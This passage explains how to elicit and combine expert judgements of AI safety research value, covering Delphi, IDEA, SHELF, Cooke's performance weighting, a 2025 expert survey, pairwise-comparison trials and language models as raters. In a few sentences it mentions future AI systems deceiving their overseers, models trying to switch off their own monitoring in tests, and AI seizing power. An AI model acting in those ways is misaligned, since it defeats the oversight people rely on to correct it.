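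Each expert then answers alone. In a common four-step format, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. Experts who answer this way are less overconfident than those who have to supply fixed percentiles. Suppose an expert answers 5, 80 and 20, with 70 percent confidence. To compare her answers with the others', the organiser stretches her interval to a common confidence level, such as 90 percent. Hemming and colleagues describe a study that stretched intervals linearly, which here would give 0.7 to 97. Stretching on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios better, gives 3.4 to 119. The difference is large at the low end, where the relevance weight is 140 with linear stretching and 30 with logarithmic.

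The organiser now shows the panel all the answers, and the experts discuss their reasons. They may discover that half of them were thinking only of trojans planted by outside attackers, while the other half included sabotage by employees. Then each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these.

Averaging the end points of experts' intervals, the obvious way to combine them, can give very misleading results. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90 percent intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging gives 5 to 6, a narrow interval that both experts consider almost impossible. Linear pooling averages the probabilities instead, which puts half the combined distribution's weight near each expert's answer. In one of their studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their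 medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to the true number, 200.

### Where Delphi, IDEA and SHELF differ

Three well-known protocols follow this outline but handle the discussion and the final answer differently. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is popular in ecology. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, comes from statisticians at the University of Sheffield.

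| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | None; they answer questionnaires anonymously | Open discussion, by email or in person | A workshop with a trained facilitator |
| After the first estimates | Experts see a summary of the answers and comments, and answer again | Experts see each other's answers, discuss them, and answer once more in private | Experts explain their differences and work towards one joint answer |
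| Final answer | Usually the median of the last round | An average of the second private estimates | One distribution that the group agrees on |

In SHELF, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion, though they can keep their own opinions. This works well when the experts have different pieces of the same evidence, but less well for relevance weights in AI safety, where the participants' initial weights may differ by a factor of a thousand. The joint distribution would then be either too wide to use or closest to the view of the best debater, and a reader couldn't tell that the experts had been split into two camps.

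Delphi's anonymity is useful in a small field, where a junior researcher may be reluctant to tell a possible employer that the employer's research agenda deserves a weight of 0.1. But written comments clear up misunderstandings more slowly than conversation does. IDEA lets the experts talk and still gives the analyst a separate final estimate from each of them. If the organiser also removes the names from the estimates, IDEA is probably the best starting point for quality weights.

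### Cooke's classical model

All three protocols usually treat the experts as equals. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed giving more say to experts who do well on a test. His method, the classical model, produces a *panel weight* for each expert, which is her share in the combined answer. (A panel weight applies to a rater. A quality weight applies to the research she rates.)

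The test consists of calibration questions, usually 10 to 15. The organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5 percent quantile (the value she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below), a median, and a 95 percent quantile. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are right, in the long run 5 percent of the true answers will fall in the first bin, 45 percent in each of the middle two, and 5 percent in the last.

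The calibration score measures how far the actual shares, s, are from the expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). For N questions, the analyst computes

D = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p)

and looks up the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. This is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Empty bins add nothing to the sum.

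For example, suppose an expert answers 10 questions and the truth falls in the four bins 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. The outer bins each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, and the middle bins each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The sum is 0.311, so D = 20 × 0.311 = 6.2, and the score is about 0.10. Other results for 10 questions are:

| True answers in the four bins | D | Calibration score |
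|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The score falls very fast. An expert with four surprises in ten still scores 0.10, but one with eight scores almost zero. Hemming and colleagues point out that an expert whose median is *exactly* right nine times out of ten can fail the test, as in the fourth row, because by convention a true value equal to the median goes in the second bin. This is unlikely with continuous quantities but could easily happen with small counts.

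An expert could get a decent calibration score by giving enormous intervals, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10 percent. If one of an expert's four bins has probability p and covers a share b of this range, it contributes p × ln(p / b) to her information score. The analyst adds up the four contributions for each question and averages the totals over the questions. For quantities that vary over orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the shares on a logarithmic scale. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and narrowing them to 40, 50 and 60 raises the score to 1.15.

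An expert's panel weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

In an example with three experts, Ann has bins of 0, 5, 5 and 0 and an information score of 0.55, so her product is 0.30. Bob has bins of 2, 3, 3 and 2 and intervals half as wide as Ann's, so his product is 0.10 × 1.15 = 0.12. Carl has bins of 4, 1, 1 and 4. His intervals are half as wide as Bob's, which raises his information score to 1.76, but his product is only about 0.00001. With a cut-off of 0.05, Ann gets 72 percent of the weight, Bob gets 28 percent and Carl gets none.

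Some analysts use a fixed cut-off of 0.05. More often, analysts try every possible cut-off, score each resulting combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the best one. This often leaves one or two experts with all the weight. In another common variant, the analyst sets weights for each question using the width of each expert's interval, so experts can lower their own weight on topics they know less about by giving wider intervals.

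### Whether performance weights work

The main evidence comes from *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which covers 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. In all but one study, weighting experts by performance gave a higher product of calibration and information than weighting them equally. The product was 3.4 times as high on average (geometric mean).

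Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. In a later collection of 49 studies with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues would reject the hypothesis of statistical accuracy for about three-quarters of the experts at the 5 percent level. A single expert's stated range for a quality weight is therefore likely to be too narrow.

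The 3.4 overstates how well the panel weights perform, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to choose them. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be chance.

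Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8, another puts it at 0.2, and a coin lands heads in five of ten tosses. Both did equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 0.5. Removing one of the tails leaves nine tosses that favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined chance of tails falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always moves away from the missing toss. When this is done for all ten tosses, their likelihood is about 1 percent of what it was under the 0.5 forecast. Cooke is right about the bias, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

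Colson and Cooke therefore held back more questions at a time. They set the weights with 80 percent of the calibration questions, tested them on the remaining 20 percent, and averaged over every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with probability 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. The average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. All of it came from narrower intervals, as performance weights had about double the information score of equal weights but a calibration score about a quarter lower. In the worst study, the product of the two scores was less than half as large with performance weights as with equal weights.

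With the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. They also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. For each study, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members, a thousand times. If the experts differed only in luck, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed those of 95 percent of the shuffled panels in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They argue that this also refutes equal weighting, but that goes too far. Even when experts differ in skill, ten questions can be too few to show who is better, and equal weights may then still perform best.

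The same data suggest that this is a real problem. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using each of the 560 possible subsets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one subset, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%.

A panel can get much of the benefit without calibration questions. For point estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted pool. Performance weights therefore improved on equal weights by a factor of only 1.13. Cooke has a stake in the method and co-wrote all three of these papers. Hemming and colleagues, who have no such stake, applied it to 58 experts' predictions about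 the Great Barrier Reef and found a modest improvement in information and hardly any in calibration, though they didn't test it on held-back questions. They also found that experience, self-ratings and peer recommendations failed to predict who would do well, which counts against letting experts choose each other's panel weights.

### What could serve as a calibration question for research quality

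A good calibration question draws on the same knowledge as the real question and has a similar format. It should be neither easy to guess nor too hard. Preferably, it should be about the future, so that nobody can look up the answer. Such questions are scarce even in fields with good data. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find enough events on the Great Barrier Reef whose outcomes would be known within three to six months, although the reef is one of the most closely monitored ecosystems. There are three obvious candidates for calibration questions about research quality.

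One is to replicate recent experiments. The organiser picks several, pays an independent team to repeat them, and asks the panel beforehand what fraction of each original effect the team will find. This is a continuous quantity with a clear answer, and predicting it takes knowledge of how experiments go wrong. But replication doesn't cover theoretical work, and a result can replicate perfectly and still be unimportant.

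Later use by AI companies is closer to what a funder cares about. One could ask panellists how many of the next 20 safety reports from major developers will mention a given monitoring method. But most methods will appear in none, and Hemming and colleagues advise against using counts with many zeros in the classical model. Companies also don't disclose everything they use, and a panellist who works at one of them may already know the answer or be able to affect it.

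A third option is to ask what relevance weight a new panel will give the topic in three years. This question can always be asked and has exactly the right format, but it rewards experts for predicting their colleagues' opinions. If the whole field is neglecting the most important problem, the one person who sees this will get the lowest panel weight.

Even with excellent calibration questions, an expert who does well on them may be no better at judging relevance to a disaster that has never happened. In the ice-sheet study, the same physics governs last year's melting and next century's, but an AI safety panel has no such link between what it can be tested on and what it has to judge. Suppose Ann and Bob predict replications equally well but disagree about relevance in a way that no replication could resolve. Ann expects future AI systems to deceive the people overseeing them, so she gives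 interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) a relevance weight of 100. Bob thinks the main danger is criminals using AI, so he gives it a 1.

Weighting panellists by how well they forecast replications could make the panel's judgements worse. People who run experiments every week are likely to be better at predicting experimental results, and they may also share a view of which risks are real. The weighting would then tilt the panel towards that view while appearing to reward accuracy.

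Some questions get closer to the actual disagreement. For example, the organiser could ask in what percentage of test runs the next model from a certain company will try to switch off its own monitoring. Ann and Bob would probably give different answers, and the result would be known within a year or so. But it would concern today's systems in a test, so it would be only weak evidence about the disaster itself. A reasonable compromise is to use performance weights for the skill weight and for predictions about near-term results, but to give everyone equal weight on relevance and report the main camps separately.

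### The 2025 survey of AI safety priorities

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is the nearest thing to an expert panel on AI safety research. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They each chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

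O'Brien and colleagues received 546 assessments, or about five per area. They dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either statement, including everything on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Of the 76 that remained, 62 had fewer than ten importance ratings. They ranked these areas by "promise", the average importance times the average tractability. Some examples:

| Area | Importance ratings | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
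|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new capabilities as models grow | 3 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 6 |
| Access control for model weights | 4 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Analysis of loss landscapes | 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 |

The top-ranked area's position depends on three people's ratings of its importance. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have come sixth. Agreement among the raters varied widely between areas. The variance of the tractability ratings was 0.20 for detecting hidden capabilities and 2.97 for verifiable architectures. The second figure is about two-thirds of the maximum for twelve raters, which would require six to answer 1 and six to answer 5. Few of the twelve gave verifiable architectures a rating close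 to its average of 3.33.

These scores are a useful guide to what specialists find promising, but they aren't quality weights, most basically because of the scale. Promise differs by a factor of 4.6 between the first and last areas, but if the same answers were labelled 0 to 4, the factor would be 9.8 and access control would drop from 44th to 48th. Someone who strongly agrees that something would "significantly" reduce a risk also hasn't said by how much, and five answer options can't capture differences as large as those in the CAIS models. Asking about ratios would avoid the problem, and researchers have tried this in experiments where people compare works in pairs.

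Another reason is that different people rated different areas. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting first authors of important papers in each area, then let participants choose what to rate. An area's score may therefore come largely from people who have built their careers on it. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous, and they suggest recording each rater's specialty next time. IAPS's web summary, *Expert Survey*, reports that 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable, and interprets this as a sign of broad optimism. But this result is unsurprising if many of the experts rated their own field, since they probably consider it worth funding.

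Tractability also belongs under solvability, so using promise as a relevance weight would count tractability twice. The importance ratings alone are closer to relevance, but the threshold of 100 deaths is far below the catastrophes that many AI safety researchers have in mind.

Finally, the participants answered once, without intervals, discussion or calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues distinguish sharply between structured elicitation and mailing a questionnaire to many experts in the hope that enough of them reply. O'Brien and colleagues call their own results directional. An organiser could build on their work by keeping the list of areas, choosing 10 or 12 people from different camps, and having each of them compare every area with the same reference topic, using the four-step format. Comparing all 105 areas this way would take far too long, but the 20 categories might fit into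 a day or two.

### How someone could manipulate a panel

Cooke's product of calibration and information is, in the long run, a proper scoring rule, which means that an expert gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. This gives her a reason to be honest on the calibration questions, but not when she assigns relevance weights, because nobody will ever find out the right answers to those. An expert can earn a large panel weight by answering the calibration questions honestly and then exaggerate the relevance of her own topic.

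Performance weights make it more rewarding to inflate a rating. Suppose only Ann and Bob are left on the panel, and Ann raises her rating of her own topic's relevance from 1 to 10. With equal weights, the panel's average rises by 4.5. With Ann's 72 percent share, it rises by about 6.5. In larger groups, it helps to use the panel's median instead of its mean. If nine people say 1 and a tenth says 100, the mean is 10.9 but the median is still 1. But a lone expert who says 100 has no effect on the median even when she is right.

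The organiser has more influence than any single expert, starting with the choice of panel. If half of a field gives a topic a relevance weight of 1 and the other half gives it 0.1, a balanced panel of ten averages 0.55. With eight people from the first group the average is 0.82, and with eight from the second it is 0.28. These differences can arise even when every panellist is honest and an excellent researcher. Article writers, conference committees and funders would each choose a different panel and consider the choice obvious, so the list of invitations needs as much scrutiny as the answers.

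The wording of the questions also affects the panel's answers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking about $10 million over two years puts long-term research at a disadvantage. Raising a threshold from 100 deaths to a billion shifts the advantage from work on accidents and crime to work on AI systems that seize power. An organiser can also influence the answers through the briefing material, because a panellist who knows little about an area will rely on its one-paragraph description, which can mention the area's best result or its worst failure. In the classical model, the organiser also picks the calibration questions, and a set of ten will favour experimenters if it covers training experiments, or security specialists if it covers software vulnerabilities.

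These tricks take almost no effort and are difficult to detect from the final numbers. The best protection is to have opponents share the work of setting up the panel. Each camp could nominate a third of the members and write an equal number of the calibration questions, and the remaining third of the members would come from neighbouring fields. The organiser would publish the questions, the briefing and the rule for combining answers before anyone responds, and give half the panel a second version of the most contested question. If raising the threshold from a thousand deaths to a million changes the relevance weight by a factor of five, the range should include both values.

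## Comparing research works in pairs

An organiser who needs ratios instead of ratings can show a rater two works and ask how many times as valuable the first is as the second. The rater only needs an opinion about two works at a time, not a unit of research value or an overview of the field. The organiser then finds the set of values that best fits all the answers.

These values are for finished works, so the organiser still has to divide each one by the effort the work took to get quality weights. If a paper worth 50 took two years and another worth 10 took three months, a year of work was worth 25 on the first and 40 on the second.

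### Which is better, or how many times better

The older kind of question asks only which of two items is better. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that a person's impression of an item varies at random around a typical value. When two items are close, the impressions often come out in the wrong order, so the share of people who prefer one of them indicates the distance between them. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 uses a similar idea with a simpler formula:

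probability that A beats B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The analyst chooses the set of scores for all items, including a and b, that makes the observed answers most likely. If three-quarters of raters prefer A to B, e^a is three times e^b.

This factor of three is the odds that a rater prefers A, not the ratio of A's value to B's. Careful raters might split three to one over a paper that is 10 percent better, while careless raters might split the same way over one that is 100 times better. If everyone prefers A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is infinite, whether A is worth twice as much as B or a thousand times as much. The model works well for ranking, but it doesn't give the value ratios needed to calculate effective effort.

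### Fitting values to inconsistent answers

Suppose a rater says that paper A is worth 10 times as much as B, that B is worth 20 times as much as C, and that A is worth 25 times as much as C. Her first two answers imply that A is worth 200 times as much as C, which is eight times her direct answer.

The usual solution is a least-squares fit on logarithms. As Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, set it out, the analyst chooses the values w that minimise

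sum over the answered pairs of [log(answer for i against j) − log(w_i / w_j)]²

Logarithms treat an answer that is twice too high and one that is half what it should be as equally large errors. If the rater has compared every pair, the solution for each item is the geometric mean of her ratios for it, including a 1 for the item against itself:

- A: (1 × 10 × 25)^(1/3) = 6.30
- B: (1/10 × 1 × 20)^(1/3) = 1.26
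- C: (1/25 × 1/20 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.126

Setting C to 1 gives B = 10 and A = 50. The fit changes each answer by a factor of 2 (from 10 to 5, 20 to 10, and 25 to 50), splitting the eightfold contradiction equally among the three. Each answer is off by 0.30 in base-10 logarithms, and the squared errors add up to 0.27. Keeping the first two answers and ignoring the third would give a total of 0.82.

The same fit works when the rater has skipped some pairs. Csató and Bozóki note that it has a unique solution as long as a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other.

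One way to check a rater's consistency is to calculate the factor by which her chained answers differ from her direct one, which is 8 here. The conventional check accepts her answers if they are at most a tenth as inconsistent as random ones. But the random answers are whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals, so the threshold doesn't suit research, where a rater might well answer 1,000. An organiser can also run the check while the rater is still working. In an example about summer houses, Csató and Bozóki found that inconsistency jumped after the seventh of fifteen comparisons, which suggests asking the person to reconsider that answer. Such checks make a rater's weights more reliable, though she may only be learning to repeat the same mistake.

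### Six researchers and fifteen documents

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops estimation tools, tried ratio questions on research in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022). He asked six researchers in effective altruism to compare 15 documents, ranging from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each person spent one to two hours on the task. Sempere had hoped to combine their answers into a standard unit of research value, but gave up after seeing how inconsistent the answers were.

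The six raters ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, but they disagreed about how much more valuable the best document was than the worst. The ratio ranged from about 130,000 (5.1 orders of magnitude) for one rater to 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude) for another, with an average of 7.6 orders of magnitude. This disagreement is tolerable for choosing the best document but too large for adding up effective effort.

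A commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and the book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the book has 100,000 times as many readers, covers an issue over 1,000 times as important, and makes 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplying such factors quickly produces enormous ratios, especially if the same advantage is counted twice (a book may have more readers *because* it makes more new points). Another commenter pointed to an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five.

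Individual raters also contradicted themselves. Three of Misha Yagudin's comparisons, multiplied together (2 × 100 × 2), implied that one document was worth 400 times as much as another, but he said 33 when he compared the two directly. A least-squares fit to those four answers alone would put the ratio at 62. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, yet two of the documents he rated differed in value by a factor of 10 according to one set of his comparisons and 50,000 according to another.

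In both cases the chain gave the larger number. People may exaggerate small differences or hesitate to state very large ones. If they exaggerate, the error compounds with each step in the chain. Ranking 15 documents from worst to best takes 14 steps, so overstating each step by a factor of three would inflate the total range by a factor of 3^14, or nearly 5 million. Some of the 7.6 orders of magnitude may have come from such exaggeration.

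Instead of using least squares, Sempere picked a reference document and took the geometric mean of all chains that led steadily up or down to it. The result therefore depends on the reference. In the three-paper example, using C as the reference puts B at 20 times C, while using A puts it at 7 times C. Least squares gives 10 in either case, and one commenter suggested it as an improvement.

One rater, Linch Zhang, had written two of the documents. He valued one well above the other raters' estimates, but his value for the other was towards the low end. Two documents are too few to show whether people favour their own work, but an organiser loses little by leaving out comparisons that involve a rater's own work. A deeper concern is that raters will enter a number even when they have little intuition for the answer. One commenter reported having very little intuition for the impact of research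 without thinking about it at length, because so much depends on whether specific effects materialise.

### Nine AI safety grants

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) repeated the exercise that September with more structure. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had made nine AI safety grants of over $10,000 in 2018. Six people, four of whom had taken part in the first experiment, compared these grants. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted. They estimated, in hindsight, the counterfactual value of each grant rather than of the project it paid for.

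Five of the six participants gave 90 percent intervals using two methods. One was the app for comparing pairs, which was the only method the sixth participant used. The other was a tree, in which participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03 percent, which would convert all his ratios into absolute terms.

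In many cases, the same person's two intervals for the same grant didn't overlap. Two intervals that both contain the truth must overlap, so if people's 90 percent intervals contained the truth 90 percent of the time, the two would fail to overlap in at most 20 percent of cases. Frequent gaps therefore mean that the intervals were too narrow, or that the two methods led people to answer different questions.

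The five participants who had used both methods then saw their two sets of results side by side and gave a best guess of each grant's value. Sempere scaled these guesses to a total of 100. Many put most of the value in a single grant. One participant gave 71 points to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as many as to the next grant.

About a month after the first estimates, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and everyone divided roughly 100 points among them. The estimates were now much closer together. For the first grant on the list, the narrowest of the six intervals ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. All six included the range from 48 to 54, though the widest was so wide that it would overlap with almost any other interval.

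### Why the estimates came closer

One explanation is that the participants shared information. They knew different things about the grants, and someone who learns that a grantee now holds a senior post at an AI company has good reason to raise her estimate. Another explanation is social pressure, because it is awkward to be the only person in a small group of colleagues who thinks a grant was worthless.

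Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. He cites a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people with the same starting beliefs shouldn't "agree to disagree" once they know each other's views. But the theorem assumes people are rational, and social pressure can lead them to change their minds irrationally. Sempere also notes that deferring to the best-informed person could improve the estimates.

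Some participants were sceptical of the method. One thought the convergence came from common sense and from people moving points between grants, and had little to do with comparing pairs. Another called the results mediocre because the estimates varied widely, though he still favoured relative estimates and thought they could improve a lot.

Everyone had also received a briefing in which Sempere summarised the grants and gave some of his own opinions. He later called this suboptimal but wasn't very worried, comparing it to forecasters anchoring on a base rate. Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft, replied that he would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and that Sempere naturally thought the anchor was accurate because the opinions were his. People read the briefing before making their first estimates, so it doesn't easily explain why the estimates moved closer after the discussion,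 but it does mean they were never fully independent.

The switch from means before the discussion to medians after it may also have contributed. When a person's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, her mean can be many times her median, so people's medians will often look more alike than their means.

A better design would use several groups that never meet. Suppose four groups of five people discuss the same grants separately, and the groups' average scores for one grant range from 5 to 60 points beforehand. If people are sharing good information, the four averages should move closer together. If they are giving in to pressure, the members of each group will agree with one another, but the averages may stay as far apart as before. The organiser would have to provide only facts and sources, since an opinionated briefing could also bring the averages together. It would also help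 to have some people read the arguments without attending, and to ask everyone for a private estimate a month later. One of Sempere's participants only read the notes, but one person isn't enough for a comparison.

Anthropic has come closer to such a test with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 paired comparisons of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better and discussed their choices, and the team kept only the judgements it was highly confident in. Agreement with researchers outside the process rose from 53 percent, barely above chance, to 68 percent. These outsiders took no part in the discussions, so pressure can't have made them agree. But removing uncertain judgements would also raise agreement, and the two figures don't separate this from the effect of discussion. Anthropic also gives a higher estimate of 77 percent for how often researchers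 agree with the benchmark.

### A larger trial with software projects

The largest recent trial of ratio questions was Deep Funding, an experiment in distributing money to the open-source software projects that the Ethereum blockchain depends on. The *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) covers 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors saw the same pair of projects, they agreed on which was more important 63 percent of the time for core projects and 89 percent of the time for a more varied set. Jurors who took longer to answer didn't seem to do better.

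The author, who had volunteered on the project and had long been enthusiastic about paired comparison, concluded that it was ready for wider use. The 63 percent comes from only 60 pairs, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way. If one project in each pair really is more important and jurors make mistakes independently, 63 percent agreement means each juror is right about three-quarters of the time. A field whose projects are all fairly good would look more like the core set.

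The jurors' ratios were more of a problem than the order. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, written by the developer of a later jury tool, reports that the median juror's answer was 5, but the median ratio after fitting all the answers together was only 1.8. The developer concluded that jurors exaggerate differences by a factor of about three. But disagreement alone could produce most of this gap. The jurors disagreed about the order 40 percent of the time, as they would if 72 percent favoured one project in each pair and 28 percent favoured the other. If every answer were 5, the geometric mean would then be 5^(0.72 − 0.28), or about 2, which is close to the fitted 1.8.

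One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing code in it. After fitting, Solidity received about a quarter of the funding. In the example with three papers, changing the answer of 25 to 999 would raise A from 50 to 584 times C, so a single rater with a stake in the result can change the weights greatly. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* fitted the weights with the Huber loss, which penalizes small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size. This reduces the influence of extreme answers, including honest ones.

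Raters also need to judge some of the same pairs. Gasquez's *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* reports that in one Deep Funding dataset of 407 comparisons, 78.5 percent of the pairs were judged by only one juror. An analyst can't easily tell whether an unusual answer about such a pair reflects the projects or the juror.

### Language models as raters

Language models can compare far more pairs than people have time for. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare random pairs of the 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and ranked the papers with the Bradley-Terry model. Comparing less than 2 percent of all possible pairs was enough for a good ranking. At the largest scale tested, the papers the model chose averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for those the human reviewers chose and 8.6 expected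 from a random selection. When the same model rated each paper individually instead, most ratings were 6 or 7, and the chosen papers averaged 11.4 citations.

This is good evidence that pairs work better than ratings for this model, but weaker evidence that the model judges quality. It accepted 41 percent of the papers that people had accepted. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 48 percent overlap between two human committees at another conference, but choosing papers at random would have matched 31 percent at ICLR's acceptance rate. The model accepted 12 percent of papers on learning theory, while people accepted 50 percent, and it favoured familiar topics and prestigious institutions. In AI safety, that could disadvantage theoretical agendas and independent researchers.

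On TASTE, the model Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 48 percent of the time at low effort and 60 percent at maximum effort. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even the higher score may be little better than chance. The model scored low partly because it gave proposals too much credit for answering the prompt they had been written for.

Ratio questions bring out other biases. When the developer of the Verdict tool had a language model imitate jurors, it tended to choose the first project listed and to answer with round numbers such as 5. An organiser can detect the first bias by asking about each pair in both orders. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes a different solution, giving the model a suggested answer based on existing scores and telling it to disagree less than 10 percent of the time. Human jurors then saw the model's recommendation next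 to each pair. They liked having help, but their answers were no longer independent of those scores.

### Practical choices

**Number of comparisons.** Fifteen works make 105 pairs. Fourteen comparisons are enough to connect them all, but they leave no way to check whether the answers are consistent. Sempere's app chose pairs with merge sort, a sorting procedure that needs at most 45 comparisons. It also prevents raters from saying that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which keeps the results consistent but hides some of the raters' confusion. Comparing every work with the best and the worst one takes 27 comparisons and avoids long chains, in which errors build up. If each answer is typically off by a factor of 2 in a random direction, a chain of 14 is typically off by a factor of about 13.

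**Definition of value.** Some of Sempere's first participants weren't sure what "value" meant. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, people valued outcomes relative to training one extra technical alignment researcher, which had a median value of $125,000. One outcome was improving US AI policy by "5 percentage points", and a commenter objected that clarifying this phrase in any way would probably change his estimates wildly.

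**Point estimates or distributions.** A distribution shows how unsure a rater is, but it is easy to misread. Software often treats "1 to 1,000" as a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Its median is 32 but its mean is 287, so a rater who had about 30 in mind ends up giving the work about nine times the expected value he intended. One participant in the grants experiment found that his point estimates and his intervals didn't match, and suspected this was why. For adding up effective effort, it is safer to ask raters for the expected value directly and for a range separately.

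Separate ranges also leave out how similar works compare with each other. In 2023 the institute behind Sempere's experiments proposed storing judgements as relative value functions, short programs that give a distribution for the ratio between any two items. Someone might be unsure by a factor of 100,000 how much good $1 does, and equally unsure about $5. Treating the two ranges as independent puts $1 ahead of $5 more than a third of the time. A function that stores the ratio of about 5 avoids this mistake. The same would apply to two papers on one research agenda if the rater doubts the agenda but knows which paper is better.

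**Negative values.** Some participants thought that certain grants had done harm, which ratios handle badly. "A is twice B" is true both when A does twice as much good as B and when it does twice as much damage. Geometric means don't work with negative numbers either, and Sempere, who hadn't planned for them, reports that they badly disrupted his combined estimates. Raters can instead compare each work with a reference that everyone considers useful, and give a negative number to any work they think is harmful.

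Combining raters' values by geometric mean can give a different ranking from averaging each work's share of total value. Suppose one rater values three works at 50, 10 and 1, and another values them at 1, 10 and 1,000. The third work ranks first under both methods, but the second work ranks above the first by geometric mean and below it by average share.

| Work | First rater's share | Second rater's share | Average share | Share using geometric means |
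|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 0.1% | 41% | 15% |
| B | 16% | 1% | 9% | 21% |
| C | 2% | 99% | 50% | 65% |

Geometric means put B ahead of A because neither rater thinks B is terrible, while average shares put A well ahead because one rater thinks it is the best of the three. If the raters belong to rival schools and one of them is probably right, average shares make more sense, since B is a poor choice on either view. Average shares also limit how much a rater can gain by using huge numbers, because each rater's shares add up to 100 percent. If some values are negative, however, the total can be close to zero. Two works worth 10 and −9 would have shares of 1,000 and −900 percent, so it is better to divide by the sum of their absolute values, 19.

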